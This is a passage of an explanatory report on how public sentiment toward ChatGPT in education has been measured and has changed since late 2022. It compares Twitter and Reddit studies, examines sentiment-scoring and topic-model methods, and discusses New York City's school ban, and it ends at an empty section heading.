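# Public sentiment toward generative AI in education since the launch of ChatGPT

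## The launch, the measurements and the claim of an early shock

Generative AI is software that writes text or makes images on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. Education immediately became one of the most discussed subjects connected with it. Students, teachers and university staff have argued ever since about cheating, the value of essays and homework, and what students still need to learn to do for themselves. Researchers have tried to measure public sentiment on these questions by using software to analyse millions of social media posts and by conducting surveys.

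Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, found a neutral to positive mood in tweets from ChatGPT's first seven months. Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, found a mostly negative mood in Reddit's education forums between November 2022 and April 2026. People may have been impressed by ChatGPT at first and become less positive later, or the two teams may have sampled different people talking about different things. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what happened in the winter of 2022 and how software assigns a sentiment score to a post.

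### What OpenAI released, and why schools reacted

ChatGPT was a free chatbot that answered typed requests in fluent prose, and users could then ask for changes. It ran on a language model, a statistical model that estimates how probable a sequence of words is and can therefore produce likely continuations. *ChatGPT in education* (Fütterer, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) traces the first version to an earlier model, GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on a corpus of 499 billion words. OpenAI then adjusted the model for conversation using human ratings of how appropriate its replies were. This made the replies more helpful and less often toxic, but no step checked them against a source of truth, so the program produced false statements in the same confident style as true ones.

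Koonchanok and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. TikTok took nine months to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years.

Schools and universities had their own reason to react, because much of their assessment assumes that a student who hands in a competent essay has probably done the reading, thinking and writing. ChatGPT made that assumption unsafe, since a student could now get a competent essay by typing in the question. The program composed new text each time, so teachers could not find the original with a search engine, as they could with a copied essay. Fütterer and colleagues record the fear that students would hand over their writing and thinking to the software, and that teachers could no longer rely on essays and other familiar homework. The release at the end of November added to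 the concern because it came a few weeks before final papers and examinations at many universities. Some schools restricted or blocked the tool. In academic publishing, researchers listed ChatGPT as an author on papers within a month of the release, and several journals banned the practice.

The same ability to produce fluent text on demand also raised hopes. ChatGPT could comment on a draft, explain a point again, or help a student with dyslexia put an argument into writing. Some educators wanted to redesign written assessment so that spelling and grammar would count for less and reasoning for more. A teacher could easily feel both fear and hope, so a study that gives each post a single label may miss that mixture.

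### How researchers turn posts into sentiment

No measurement of public opinion about ChatGPT predates its release. Fütterer and colleagues searched Twitter and found no mention of the name before 30 November 2022. Researchers can therefore detect an early shock only by comparing early measurements with later ones, so the later measurements matter as much as the early ones.

Social media offered the quickest record. Posts carry dates, people write them unprompted, and in 2022 Twitter still let academics download them in bulk. Koonchanok and colleagues reviewed the earlier studies and found that those of general Twitter reactions covered 2 to 41 days, while those of particular fields, including education, covered two to four months. Most early findings therefore rest on online discussion from roughly the first seven months after the launch.

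The studies all follow much the same procedure. Researchers collect posts that contain a keyword, remove advertisements, duplicates and posts from accounts that look automated, and then apply sentiment analysis, which automatically labels the tone of each text as positive, neutral or negative.

The simplest kind of sentiment analysis works from a word list. VADER, which Fütterer and colleagues used, combines a dictionary of words rated for positive or negative feeling with rules for negation ("not helpful"), emphasis, emojis and emoticons. It scores each text from −1 to +1. Its makers recommend counting a text as negative at −0.05 or below, positive at +0.05 or above, and neutral in between. The neutral band covers only a twentieth of the scale, so a single emotive word can push a short post out of it. The method is transparent and needs little computing power, but it misreads irony. For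 example, it can score "this detector is a joke" as positive because "joke", the only emotive word, is rated as positive.

A trained classifier works from examples instead. Twitter-RoBERTa is a neural network trained on 124 million tweets from January 2018 to December 2021 to model how people write on the platform, then tuned on a benchmark for tweet sentiment. For each new text, it returns the probabilities that the text is positive, neutral or negative. The 124 million tweets all predate ChatGPT, so the classifier's rating of a post about ChatGPT depends almost entirely on the words around the name. Koonchanok and colleagues used a close relative called XLM-T, trained on tweets in eight languages, and Yüce and colleagues used Twitter-RoBERTa itself, so the three teams each used a different tool.

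Yüce and colleagues turn the three probabilities into one sentiment score by subtraction:

s = P(positive) − P(negative)

If the classifier gives a post probabilities of 0.10 for positive, 0.25 for neutral and 0.65 for negative, the post's score is 0.10 − 0.65 = −0.55. The neutral probability limits how far the score can be from zero, even though it is not part of the subtraction. A post with a neutral probability of 0.25 can only score between −0.75 and +0.75.

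This score reflects how confident the classifier is about a post's tone, not how strongly the writer feels, so a mild but unmistakable complaint may get a more negative score than a furious post full of sarcasm. A score of zero is also ambiguous. A notice about a change of examination room might get 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, while a post that is half delight and half disgust might get 0.48, 0.04 and 0.48, and both would score exactly zero. Studies that report the percentage of posts under each label avoid this ambiguity, but they give a barely negative post the same weight as a wholly negative one.

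### Tone and stance

Even a perfect sentiment score measures tone only. Stance is a different thing: whether a writer favours or opposes something in particular. Suppose a student writes:

"I wrote every word of this essay myself and the detector flagged it as AI. My professor won't even look at my drafts. I feel sick."

The post's tone is negative, and any decent classifier will score it well below zero. The student is angry at the AI detector (software that estimates whether a text came from an AI) and at the professor who trusted it, but the post doesn't show what the student thinks of generative AI. The student may never have opened ChatGPT, or may use it every evening and be very fond of it. Similarly, a teacher might write, "Went back to handwritten exams this term and I love it. Best marking season in years." The tone is warm, but the teacher is probably hostile to AI in coursework.

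Yüce and colleagues found that AI detection and false accusations make up one of the largest themes in Reddit's education forums, so posts of this sort skew the average there even in a large sample. A forum where students go for help after an accusation will have a very negative average whatever its members think of ChatGPT. Surveys have an advantage here because respondents are told what they are judging. Sentiment scores are good evidence of the mood of a discussion, but weaker evidence of what people want schools to do.

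### Topic models

To find out what the posts are about, researchers use topic models, statistical methods that group texts by shared words or meanings. The older standard method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each post as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. It ignores word order and searches for the topics that best explain which words appear together. Researchers must choose the number of topics. Yüce and colleagues tried numbers from 5 to 60 and chose 18, which scored best on a measure that favors topics whose words belong together and do not recur in other topics. They discarded one topic as incoherent and named the other 17 after reading their characteristic words and posts.

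BERTopic, the newer method, first converts each post into a list of numbers that places it near posts with similar meanings, and then looks for dense clusters. Posts outside every cluster are not assigned a topic, which was the case for 48.89% of the tweets that Koonchanok and colleagues analysed.

BERTopic and LDA handled the abbreviation "LLM" differently. It stands for large language model in discussions of AI, but usually for Master of Laws in a law-school forum. BERTopic put the posts about law degrees in their own cluster. LDA, which works from word counts, scattered them among its topics on degrees and legal policy, and Yüce and colleagues had to use another language model to remove them. However, LDA found a topic that BERTopic missed, marked by the words "said", "got", "asked" and "told", which contained first-person stories of accusation and punishment.

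Topic labels deserve some caution because two people who reviewed the topic assignments of 583 Reddit posts agreed on the topic for only 43.4% of them. They agreed on which of five broad clusters a post belonged to for 62.3%, so Yüce and colleagues base their interpretation on the clusters. It is therefore safer to conclude that academic integrity takes up a large part of the discussion than that one kind of integrity post gained two points on another.

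### How an average can move when nobody changes their mind

Most findings about change over time are averages over whoever was posting. These averages are subject to composition effects, meaning they can shift because different people are posting, or because people are posting about different topics, even if no individual's opinion has changed.

Imagine a platform with two groups. Technology enthusiasts post about ChatGPT with an average sentiment score of +0.4, and teachers with an average of −0.3. In the first month enthusiasts write 80% of the posts and teachers 20%. The overall average is

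0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = +0.26.

Some months later the enthusiasts have moved on to something newer, while the teachers are busy marking. Enthusiasts now write 30% of the posts and teachers 70%:

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.09.

The average has fallen by 0.35, from clearly positive to slightly negative, although nobody has changed their mind. The fall is entirely due to the change in the groups' shares, and equals the gap between the groups (0.7) multiplied by the shift in their shares (0.5). On a chart, it would look as if the public had turned against ChatGPT.

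The effect can also hide a real change. If each group's average sentiment toward ChatGPT had risen by 0.1 over the same months, the new overall average would be +0.01, still far below +0.26. The chart would show a decline even though both groups had become more positive.

A change in topic can shift average sentiment, just as a change in speakers can. A teacher may be pleased with AI for planning lessons and furious about AI in student essays. If she writes about lesson plans in September and essays in December, her average sentiment falls even though neither opinion has changed.

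Fütterer and colleagues found that an initial burst of positive tweets about ChatGPT gave way to a more mixed reception, and they suggest that the change may partly reflect a more diverse group of people tweeting. Early adopters of a technology tend to like it, so sentiment could become more mixed as other people join the discussion.

A researcher can check whether opinion changed or only the mix of speakers did by following the same authors over time, reporting each group separately, or recalculating the later average with the earlier mix. In the example, restoring the 80/20 mix gives +0.26 in both periods, and the apparent decline disappears. These checks require a continuous record and knowledge of who the speakers are. Koonchanok and colleagues had to stop collecting tweets in June 2023 because Twitter changed its rules on data access. The record that runs to 2026 comes from Reddit, so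 the population changed along with the period.

### The shock claim

Yüce and colleagues, who found mostly negative posts, argued in May 2026 that earlier studies had more positive results because they largely reflect the first wave of adoption rather than the more settled conditions that followed. They write that the Twitter findings by Koonchanok and colleagues suggest "an early post-release 'shock' period rather than a stable trajectory of public attitudes".

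"Shock period" here means a short stretch after ChatGPT's release in which sentiment differs from its later level, in either direction. The claim is that early sentiment was unusually positive, not that people panicked and then calmed down, as the word "shock" might suggest.

This is a reasonable conjecture, since novelty wears off and the people who try a new tool in its first week are seldom typical. But Yüce and colleagues offer it as an interpretation in their review of earlier literature and do not test it in their own analysis. They report sentiment by theme and by role, with no figures by period. They divide the years into three phases based on shifts in what people talked about, though one of their statistical methods found gradual drift with no break. They also describe the Twitter findings as matching the first phase on Reddit, but readers cannot check this without sentiment figures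 for that phase.

The Twitter study also fits the claim of an early shock poorly. Negative tweets became rarer as the months passed, when they should have become more common if a burst of enthusiasm had been wearing off. The cooling may have begun only after June 2023, or sceptics may have lost interest and left the discussion first, but either explanation needs its own evidence. Koonchanok and colleagues also collected tweets about ChatGPT in general, with education as one topic among about a hundred, while every post in the Reddit collection comes from a forum for students or educators. The shock claim attributes the difference between the two studies' results to the period, but the studies also differ in platform, speakers and subject.

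### Two older accounts of how concern rises and fades

The idea that public concern flares up and subsides is much older than ChatGPT. *Up and Down with Ecology*, by the American economist Anthony Downs (1972), is the classic statement of it and describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", in which the public is frightened but confident that somebody can fix things quickly. Next, people realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention apart from "spasmodic recurrences of interest".

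Downs expected alarm and enthusiasm to arrive together, so a mixed early reaction to ChatGPT is no evidence against a shock. He was also writing about attention rather than attitude, and a person who stops posting about AI in schools may still object to it. If people who are bored leave the discussion first, those who remain have a grievance or a professional stake. Fading attention would then lower the average tone through the composition effect, even if nobody changed their mind.

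Downs also thought that institutions outlive the excitement that created them. He pointed to the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency of the American "War on Poverty" that was still running after poverty had faded as a public issue. A later study of the cycle, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), reports that organisational activity peaks with public concern or just after it. The parallel in education would be rules and detection software that schools adopted during the initial excitement and then kept. Students would still encounter and argue about them long after the general public had lost interest.

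Downs's cycle is far from a perfect fit. He held that an issue goes through the cycle when most people do not suffer from it directly and so have little to hold their attention. Student use of generative AI is now close to universal, and anyone who sets or completes assignments faces the problem every term. By Downs's reasoning, attention should last longer inside education than outside it.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) defines a technology panic as a time when the general population worries intensely about a certain technology. Her first example is radio, which spread from 6,000 sets in the United States in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and she compared their listening to an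 alcoholic's drinking. Hardly anyone worries about radio dramas now, and many parents would be delighted if their children listened to them.

Orben divides the cycle into four stages. First, society becomes worried about a new technology. Politicians then make use of the worry and hand the search for answers to scientists. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they lack a theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they have settled the question or made enough progress to guide policy, people start to worry about a newer technology instead, and the cycle begins again.

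Familiarity may be one reason that alarm about a particular technology fades. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a study from 2023, found that personal experience with a new technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young. It also points out that losing fear through familiarity does not prove that the technology is harmless.

The analogy with radio has limits. Orben's cases mostly concern adults' worries about what children do in their free time. In the dispute over generative AI, the worried adults include teachers whose own work has changed, and young people speak for themselves, often to say they have been wronged. Generative AI can also write students' homework, which radio could not. Orben's account does, however, allow for early optimism. She notes that new technologies tend to attract utopian and dystopian views at the same time, and that both assume a technology affects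 everyone in the same way.

### Four patterns, and what would count as settled

These accounts and the shock claim suggest four courses that sentiment could have taken after November 2022. Each would produce a different pattern over time in a fixed group of people, such as the same teachers or students.

| Pattern | What a fixed group would show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm that fades | High scores in the first weeks or months, then a fall to a lower level that lasts | Scores that hold or rise when the mix of speakers stays constant |
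| Alarm that fades | Low scores at first, then a rise as people use the tools and schools adapt | People who grow more worried as they gain experience |
| Conflict that persists | Little overall movement, a lasting gap between groups, and the same disputes every term | A gap that narrows, or disputes that drop out of the discussion |
| Repeated waves | Short swings that begin at datable events, such as a new model, a ban or an examination season | Large events with no swing after them |

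As Yüce and colleagues word it, the shock claim amounts to enthusiasm that fades, followed by a steadier state. Orben's history gives reason to expect alarm that fades. Downs's account is consistent with repeated waves, because interest recurs, and with persistent conflict, because institutions remain after interest declines.

Sentiment can follow more than one pattern at once. Students might grow more positive about the tools while teachers grow more negative. If both groups post equally often and shift by the same amount, the overall average stays the same, so a flat average can hide growing disagreement. In the first few months, fading enthusiasm also looks the same as the first of several waves, and only a longer record can distinguish them. Events clearly affect what people discuss. In April 2023, when Italy lifted a ban on ChatGPT, the country became the most frequent topic in the tweets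 that Koonchanok and colleagues studied. That doesn't show whether such events change anyone's attitude for longer than a few weeks.

Yüce and colleagues use the word "settled" without setting a threshold, so this report uses its own working definition. Attitudes are settled if their average level stays about the same over at least a full academic year and returns to that level after news events. The minimum is a year because complaints about cheating and false accusations can be expected to rise when students hand in final papers. Comparing October with December could make that seasonal rise look like a lasting change in attitudes.

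By this definition, attitudes can settle at a hostile or a friendly level, and students and teachers need not agree. Sentiment can also swing repeatedly, as long as it returns to its earlier level. The definition applies only to averages, so individuals may still be changing their minds in opposite directions. Detecting this requires a panel, which surveys the same people each time, rather than a repeated cross-section, which puts the same questions to a new sample.

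## December 2022 and January 2023: enthusiasm on Twitter, then a mixed reception

The first study of how people felt about ChatGPT in education covers only three days, 5 to 7 December 2022, when the program was about a week old. For *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022) collected about 18,000 English tweets containing the word "ChatGPT". They removed retweets and duplicates, then used an LDA topic model to group the remaining 10,732 tweets into nine topics.

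The team first tried an automatic sentiment tool, but it labelled some tweets as negative when they weighed good points against bad. Many tweets also included screenshots that the researchers wanted to see before judging. So they labelled 100 random tweets from each topic by hand, with two people reading each set. They used "neutral" for tweets that mixed praise with criticism or had no clear direction.

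Of the tweets about education, 52% were positive, 32% negative and 16% neutral. Tweets about entertainment, mostly people sharing poems and jokes that ChatGPT had written, were 92% positive. The positive share was 81% for software development and 75% for business. Education had the largest negative share of the nine topics, followed by tweets that tested ChatGPT with questions, at 22%. With 100 tweets per topic, education's 32% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the order of those two is uncertain. Only 5% of business tweets were negative, and that difference from education is far too large to be chance.

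Supporters wrote about using ChatGPT to prepare syllabi and grade papers, and about having a personal teacher on call. Critics expected students to hand in essays they had learned nothing from, and pointed out that plagiarism software would not catch these essays. Some users replied that ChatGPT would solve this problem itself because it would be exceptionally good at spotting text written by AI.

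Almost a third of education tweets were already negative in the first week of December, a month before New York City's ban on ChatGPT became news. Any period of near-unanimous enthusiasm about ChatGPT in education lasted a few days at most.

### Two months of tweets

Fütterer and colleagues followed the discussion from ChatGPT's release to 31 January 2023. Using Twitter's data access for academics, they downloaded tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, along with whole conversations in which the opening tweet or a reply mentioned it. This gave them 16,830,997 tweets from about 5.5 million users.

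Some of those users were bots, programs that post automatically. The team excluded accounts with more than 1,000 tweets and accounts whose names suggested they were bots, such as those containing the word "bot". They then grouped tweets by meaning and removed clusters of repetitive advertising and cryptocurrency spam. These steps removed about 88,000 tweets, roughly 0.5% of the total, but the team could not guarantee that they had caught every bot.

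The sentiment and topic analysis used only English tweets, 73% of the collection. The team ran BERTopic on 520,566 tweets that were not part of conversations, then used a classifier to assign another 526,780 retweets to the same topics. The researchers merged the resulting 128 topics by hand into 39 clusters. Education was the third largest, with 86,934 tweets, behind general talk about AI and examples of things to ask ChatGPT. Related conversations added 34,732 tweets, bringing the total to 121,666.

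The findings on education are based on less than 1% of the 16.8 million tweets. That is still a large sample, but half of the tweets used for the topic counts are retweets, so one popular headline or joke can be counted many times.

VADER, the word-list tool, then scored the tone of each tweet. Almost all tweets about ChatGPT in general were positive in the first days. The positive share soon fell and then levelled out, with small fluctuations, and the daily split moved toward 40% positive, 30% neutral and 30% negative. Positive tweets remained the largest group every day. The number of tweets grew from about 100,000 a day in early December to more than 550,000 a day at the end of January, so the early enthusiasm came from a much smaller group of people.

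Among tweets about ChatGPT in education, positive ones were the largest group every day until 5 January 2023, when negative tweets outnumbered them for the first time. After that, negative or neutral tweets led on some days and positive tweets on others. Averaged over the two months, positive tweets were still the largest group.

### What the education tweets were about

The average hides large differences between subjects. Fütterer and colleagues report sentiment for the following topics within education:

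| Topic | Share of education tweets | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of education | 3.6% | 73.3% positive |
| How educators could use ChatGPT | 2.0% | 57.1% positive |
| Ways to use ChatGPT for writing | 5.8% | 37.2% positive, 30.2% neutral, 32.6% negative |
| Bans in schools and universities | 9.9% | 30.6% positive, 25.3% neutral, 44.1% negative |
| Whether ChatGPT can replicate student papers | 4.3% | 72.4% negative |

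The most lopsided figures come from small topics. The largest topics were the general opportunities and limits of ChatGPT in education (22%), students using it to save time or cheat (18%), and its use in academic research (16%).

Tweets about cost were positive mainly because people expected AI to make education cheaper. One typical message was that anybody could now learn anything for free instead of paying thousands of dollars for a course. That view is positive about AI but unlikely to reassure universities. Tweets about how educators could use ChatGPT were also mostly positive, especially about saving time on worksheets and exams, but they made up only 2% of the discussion and so had little influence on overall sentiment.

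Fütterer and colleagues attribute the 72.4% negative figure for replicating student papers to people who thought ChatGPT could only produce formulaic essays and lacked a human writer's originality, so the figure probably doesn't reflect alarm about cheating. To illustrate the topic, they composed a sample tweet saying that no AI could imitate the charm of a paper by an undergraduate who had skipped the lectures and the reading. Someone who posts such a tweet is making fun of the software, and perhaps of the student, and doesn't feel threatened by either. A word-list tool can still score the joke as negative because it contains words such as "impossible" and "desperation".

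Some academics expressed the same contempt in the press. Gizmodo reported that professors found ChatGPT's papers wretched. It quoted Stuart Selber, an English professor at Penn State, who was tired of "gloom and doom" about technologies that were supposed to bring down higher education. Others were less dismissive. Hick, a professor who had caught a student using ChatGPT for a philosophy paper, told Vice that the essay was wrong but confident and clearly written, and would have looked good to someone who knew the material less well.

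A professor who dismisses ChatGPT's writing as bad may start to worry as it improves, while someone who already fears it may calm down once schools adapt. Fütterer and colleagues also cite research showing that people overestimate their ability to tell AI writing from human writing, so some of the early mockery may have been misplaced.

### New York's ban and its reversal

New York City's public schools, the largest school system in the United States, imposed the ban that dominated the education discussion in January 2023. On Tuesday 3 January, officials confirmed to the education news site Chalkbeat that the schools had blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks. The officials cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of its answers. Students could still use ChatGPT on their own phones or at home, and schools could request access to study the technology, so the ban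 was narrower than the headlines suggested.

GovTech's *New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT* reports that, according to a spokeswoman, the department had blocked the site in December, before the news broke, at the request of schools. Los Angeles also blocked ChatGPT in December, pending an assessment of its risks and benefits, and Baltimore County blocked it before New York's announcement, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. Seattle blocked it in December along with six other writing sites, according to District Administration. Chicago and Philadelphia did not block it.

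In February, City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023) reported that New York officials were looking for ways to use ChatGPT in teaching while preventing cheating. The public reversal came on 18 May in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. In it, Banks (2023), the head of the school system, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. He promised teachers examples, resources and a toolkit for lessons on AI.

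Banks also explained that the ban had only added ChatGPT to a list of restricted sites, including YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, that schools could ask to have unblocked. By his count, the restriction had prompted more than 1,000 news articles since January. Students in New York may barely have noticed the block, since they could get around it with a phone, but people all over the world argued about it.

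The practical effect of the reversal was unclear at first. Bloomberg Law reported the same day that the city had lifted the ban (*NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After 'Knee-Jerk' Ban*, 2023). Five days later, Klein wrote that some restriction might remain and that the department had not answered a request to clarify (*New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools*, 2023). By October the city was setting up an AI policy lab (Klein, *180 Degree Turn*, 2023). In 2026 it moved back toward restriction, according to Education Week (2026).

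### Did the ban turn the mood?

Fütterer and colleagues connect the change in education tweets to New York's announcement, and suggest that hasty policy decisions can influence public debate. The timing fits, since officials confirmed the block on 3 January and negative tweets took the lead on 5 January, after the news had had time to spread. Bans were also the fourth largest education topic, with 12,084 tweets, and New York dominated that discussion.

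It would not have taken many tweets about bans to turn a single day negative. Among those tweets, negative ones led by 13.5 percentage points. If positive tweets led by five points on all other education subjects, the day would have turned negative once tweets about bans exceeded 27% of the total. That would have been about 520 tweets on an average day in the collection, and fewer than 1,600 on a day three times as busy. A major news story could easily have prompted that many.

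This would be a composition effect, caused by a change of subject. If the ban worked this way, the mood should have recovered when people moved on to other subjects, and positive tweets did regain the lead on some later days.

Many of the negative tweets may also have come from people who liked ChatGPT. The sample tweets that Fütterer and colleagues composed for this topic include one calling New York's decision "short-sighted" and comparing it to a ban on calculators, which is negative in tone but favourable to ChatGPT. Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, likewise told Chalkbeat that the block was counterproductive. He recalled similar fears about Google and suggested that a class could work out how to improve an essay by ChatGPT.

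The word "ban" may itself have skewed the scores. AFINN, a word list similar to VADER's, rates both "ban" and "banned" at −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. VADER has its own ratings, but if its ratings for these words are similar, it will tend to score even a plain news headline about a ban as negative. The 44.1% negative figure therefore doesn't measure how many people opposed ChatGPT, or even how many opposed the ban.

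The ban explains the timing of the turn better than the overall decline in sentiment. Positive education tweets were becoming less common over the two months, and Haque and colleagues had found plenty of criticism in the first week. Negative tweets did not outnumber positive ones on any day in December, despite the earlier blocks in Los Angeles and Seattle, so restrictions alone were not enough to cause the turn. New York's ban received far more publicity, but it also came just as many schools and universities were returning from the winter break, when teachers had fresh reasons to think about homework. The daily totals cannot separate the effect of the news from that of the new term.

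### Did experience cool the enthusiasm?

Another possibility is that people liked ChatGPT less as they got to know it. Fütterer and colleagues suggest that extra weeks gave users time to discover its weaknesses first-hand and think about the consequences. This would fit a gradual decline, and could also explain why the lead changed on a day with no special event, since a slowly shrinking lead can disappear without one.

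However, people noticed ChatGPT's main weakness almost at once. In the tweets from 5 to 7 December, Haque and colleagues found users complaining that it gave wrong answers with complete confidence. One had tried it on chemistry problems and got answers in the wrong units. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, had already temporarily banned answers written by ChatGPT because so many were incorrect. If opinion soured because people discovered such errors, much of the souring should have happened in the first week.

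Experience can also make people more favourable. Banks changed course partly because of teachers who were already using AI, including some at a middle school in Queens who had students check the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. Negative tweets about ChatGPT in general also became rarer later in 2023, which suggests that dislike did not steadily grow with familiarity.

The Twitter data don't record who had tried ChatGPT, so they can't show whether using it affected people's opinions. A complaint about essays might come from a professor who had tested the program for a month or from someone who had read a headline. A study could test this by comparing users with people who had only heard about ChatGPT, or by following the same users as they gained experience.

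### Did less enthusiastic people arrive later?

The remaining explanation is that early enthusiasts kept their opinions while more sceptical people joined the conversation. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues studied this in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using 3,793,601 tweets by 1,606,270 users from nearly the same two months. Only about 20% of these users had joined the conversation by the twelfth day, so the makeup of the group could still change a lot after that.

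The team measured each tweet's stance toward ChatGPT and its impact instead of its tone, using the language model GPT-4o mini to label it favourable, neutral or unfavourable. In a check of 500 tweets, 87% of the labels matched a human reader's. The researchers had first tried standard sentiment tools, but rejected them because their results agreed too poorly with human judgement. By their measure, 51% of tweets were neutral, 31% positive and 18% negative, a more neutral split than VADER's 40–30–30.

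The team also used the model to infer users' occupations from their profiles, where possible. They matched these to O\*NET, an American database that rates how much writing, programming and mathematics skill each occupation requires. They then estimated how each skill related to the timing of a user's first tweet and to the stance of the tweets, holding constant the other skills and some characteristics of the user's country.

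People in occupations that need more programming joined the Twitter discussion of ChatGPT earlier, while writers, authors and editors were among the later to join. Each extra point on the programming scale, which ran from 0 to about 5, was associated with a roughly 10% higher rate of joining at any given moment. Each extra point for writing was associated with a rate about 3% lower. It was also associated with about 10% lower odds of a positive rather than a neutral tweet, but with no difference in the odds of a negative one.

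The estimates from Rauchfleisch and colleagues only partly support their description of technical people in general as both early to the discussion and positive. Programming skill predicted joining the discussion early but had no clear relation to stance, while mathematical skill predicted a more positive stance but had no clear relation to timing. Writing skill was the only one of the three with a clear relation to both, as people with that skill joined later and were less positive.

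Differences between countries, by contrast, would on their own have made the conversation more positive over time. Users in countries that score high on individualism, a measure of how far a culture puts personal over group interests, joined earlier and were more negative about ChatGPT than the users from less individualistic countries who joined later.

The most direct evidence comes from an additional model of each user's average stance, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average fell by about 0.001 for each day that a user waited before first tweeting about ChatGPT. Someone who started at the end of January would thus be about 0.06 less positive than an otherwise similar user who started on the first day. In such a large sample, that difference is real but small. If the "almost all" tweets that VADER rated positive in the first days were at least 90%, the lead of positive over negative tweets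 fell from at least 80 points to about 10, or by at least 0.7 on the same scale. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but an effect of 0.06 is far too small to explain a fall of that size.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the discussion became more critical mainly because new people joined it, not because early adopters changed their minds. Their analysis can't establish this, because it doesn't compare earlier and later tweets by the same people. Users in their collection wrote an average of 2.4 tweets, so most people tweeted close to the day they joined the discussion. A user who first tweeted in late January may have already been sceptical, or may have been responding to the same discouraging news as everyone else that week, and the model would show a decline in either case.

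Events could change the tone within particular groups. On 10 December, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and the tweet drew many angry replies from writers, editors and art directors. Some of them may have started discussing ChatGPT because of that tweet, while others may have been discussing it happily before then.

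## Twitter through 2023: fewer negative posts

Fütterer and colleagues stopped collecting tweets at the end of January 2023, when sentiment toward ChatGPT in education was changing daily. Koonchanok and colleagues tracked tweets about ChatGPT on all subjects over a longer period and found that the share of negative tweets fell from 21.75% in December 2022 to 13.94% in June 2023.

### Six months of tweets under one hashtag

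The team worked from a public file of tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT. Their copy covers 5 December 2022 to 10 June 2023. Cleaning, which included dropping the most active 1% of accounts as likely bots, left 314,645 tweets.

To choose a classifier, the researchers labelled 1,000 random tweets by hand and compared their labels with those from three programs. They calculated the share of positive, neutral and negative tweets that each program labelled the same way they had, then averaged the three shares. A program can't score well on this measure by calling every tweet neutral. Random guessing scored 32.8%, VADER 51.0%, Twitter-RoBERTa 65.9% and XLM-T 67.6%, so they used XLM-T.

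That is still a modest score, and XLM-T labelled more tweets positive and fewer negative than the researchers did. Over the whole period it rated 35.28% of tweets as positive, 45.79% as neutral and 18.92% as negative, but the true negative share was probably higher.

Bias in the program could produce a downward trend only if it changed over time. If critics wrote plain insults in December and dry jokes in May, the program would miss more of the criticism in May, and the negative share would fall even if opinion stayed the same. Hand-labelling a sample from every month would show whether this happened. VADER's low score also matters for Fütterer and colleagues' finding that negative education tweets overtook positive ones on 5 January, which relied on VADER.

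### Where the negative share went

Between December and June, the share of negative tweets fell by 7.81 percentage points. The neutral share rose by 5.63 points, equal to 72% of that drop, and the positive share rose by 2.18 points.

The lead of positive over negative tweets grew by about 10 points, as the positive share rose 2.18 points and the negative share fell 7.81. Most of this growth came from neutral tweets, such as news, questions and tips, replacing negative ones, so approval rose less than the wider lead suggests.

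June covers only ten days, so its 13.94% negative share is a weak end point. An earlier version of the analysis by Koonchanok and colleagues, which stopped on 17 March 2023, allows a rough check of the decline. It covered 174,840 tweets, of which 20.07% were negative. Subtracting these from the full collection leaves about 140,000 later tweets, of which about 17.5% were negative. The subtraction is approximate because the team partly changed how it prepared the tweets between versions.

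By this calculation, the negative share fell by about 2.6 points from the earlier tweets to the later ones. A steady decline from 21.75% to 13.94% would have produced a gap of roughly four points. The finding of a decline therefore depends little on June's data, but the decline was probably smaller than the headline figures suggest.

### Education under the same hashtag

Education was the most discussed topic in the full collection. Koonchanok and colleagues compared the sentiment of each major topic in weeks 1 to 12 and weeks 13 to 25. For education, the positive share rose and the negative share fell. They show the size of these changes only in a plot.

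Sentiment about healthcare, art and prompt engineering (wording requests to ChatGPT) improved in the same way. In marketing and writing, negative tweets became rarer while the positive share barely changed. Tweets about cybersecurity and jobs were mostly negative at first and changed little. Lawyers were the only topic on which positive tweets became rarer and negative ones more common.

Because the team measured each topic separately, a shift of attention from one topic to another, such as from jobs to art, cannot explain the improvement in sentiment about education. A shift within education still could, for example if teachers tweeted about cheating in January and lesson plans in April.

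The dates of the comparison also help to reconcile it with the decline in sentiment in January. Counting from 5 December, week 12 ends on 26 February and week 25 on 28 May, so all of January falls in the earlier period and the partial month of June is excluded. Both teams could be right if education tweets became more negative in January and recovered in spring. In that case, sentiment may not have risen above its level in the first week of December. A monthly series for education tweets would show whether this happened, and the file contains the dates needed to make one.

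In the version that ends in March, the team matched users' profile descriptions to a list of occupations. People in teaching had the largest share of positive tweets of any group, at 39.9%, and people in research had the largest share of negative tweets, at 22.4%. These tweets cover all topics, not only education, and teachers who use the software's hashtag are unlikely to be typical of their profession.

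### Education tweets and the events of the winter

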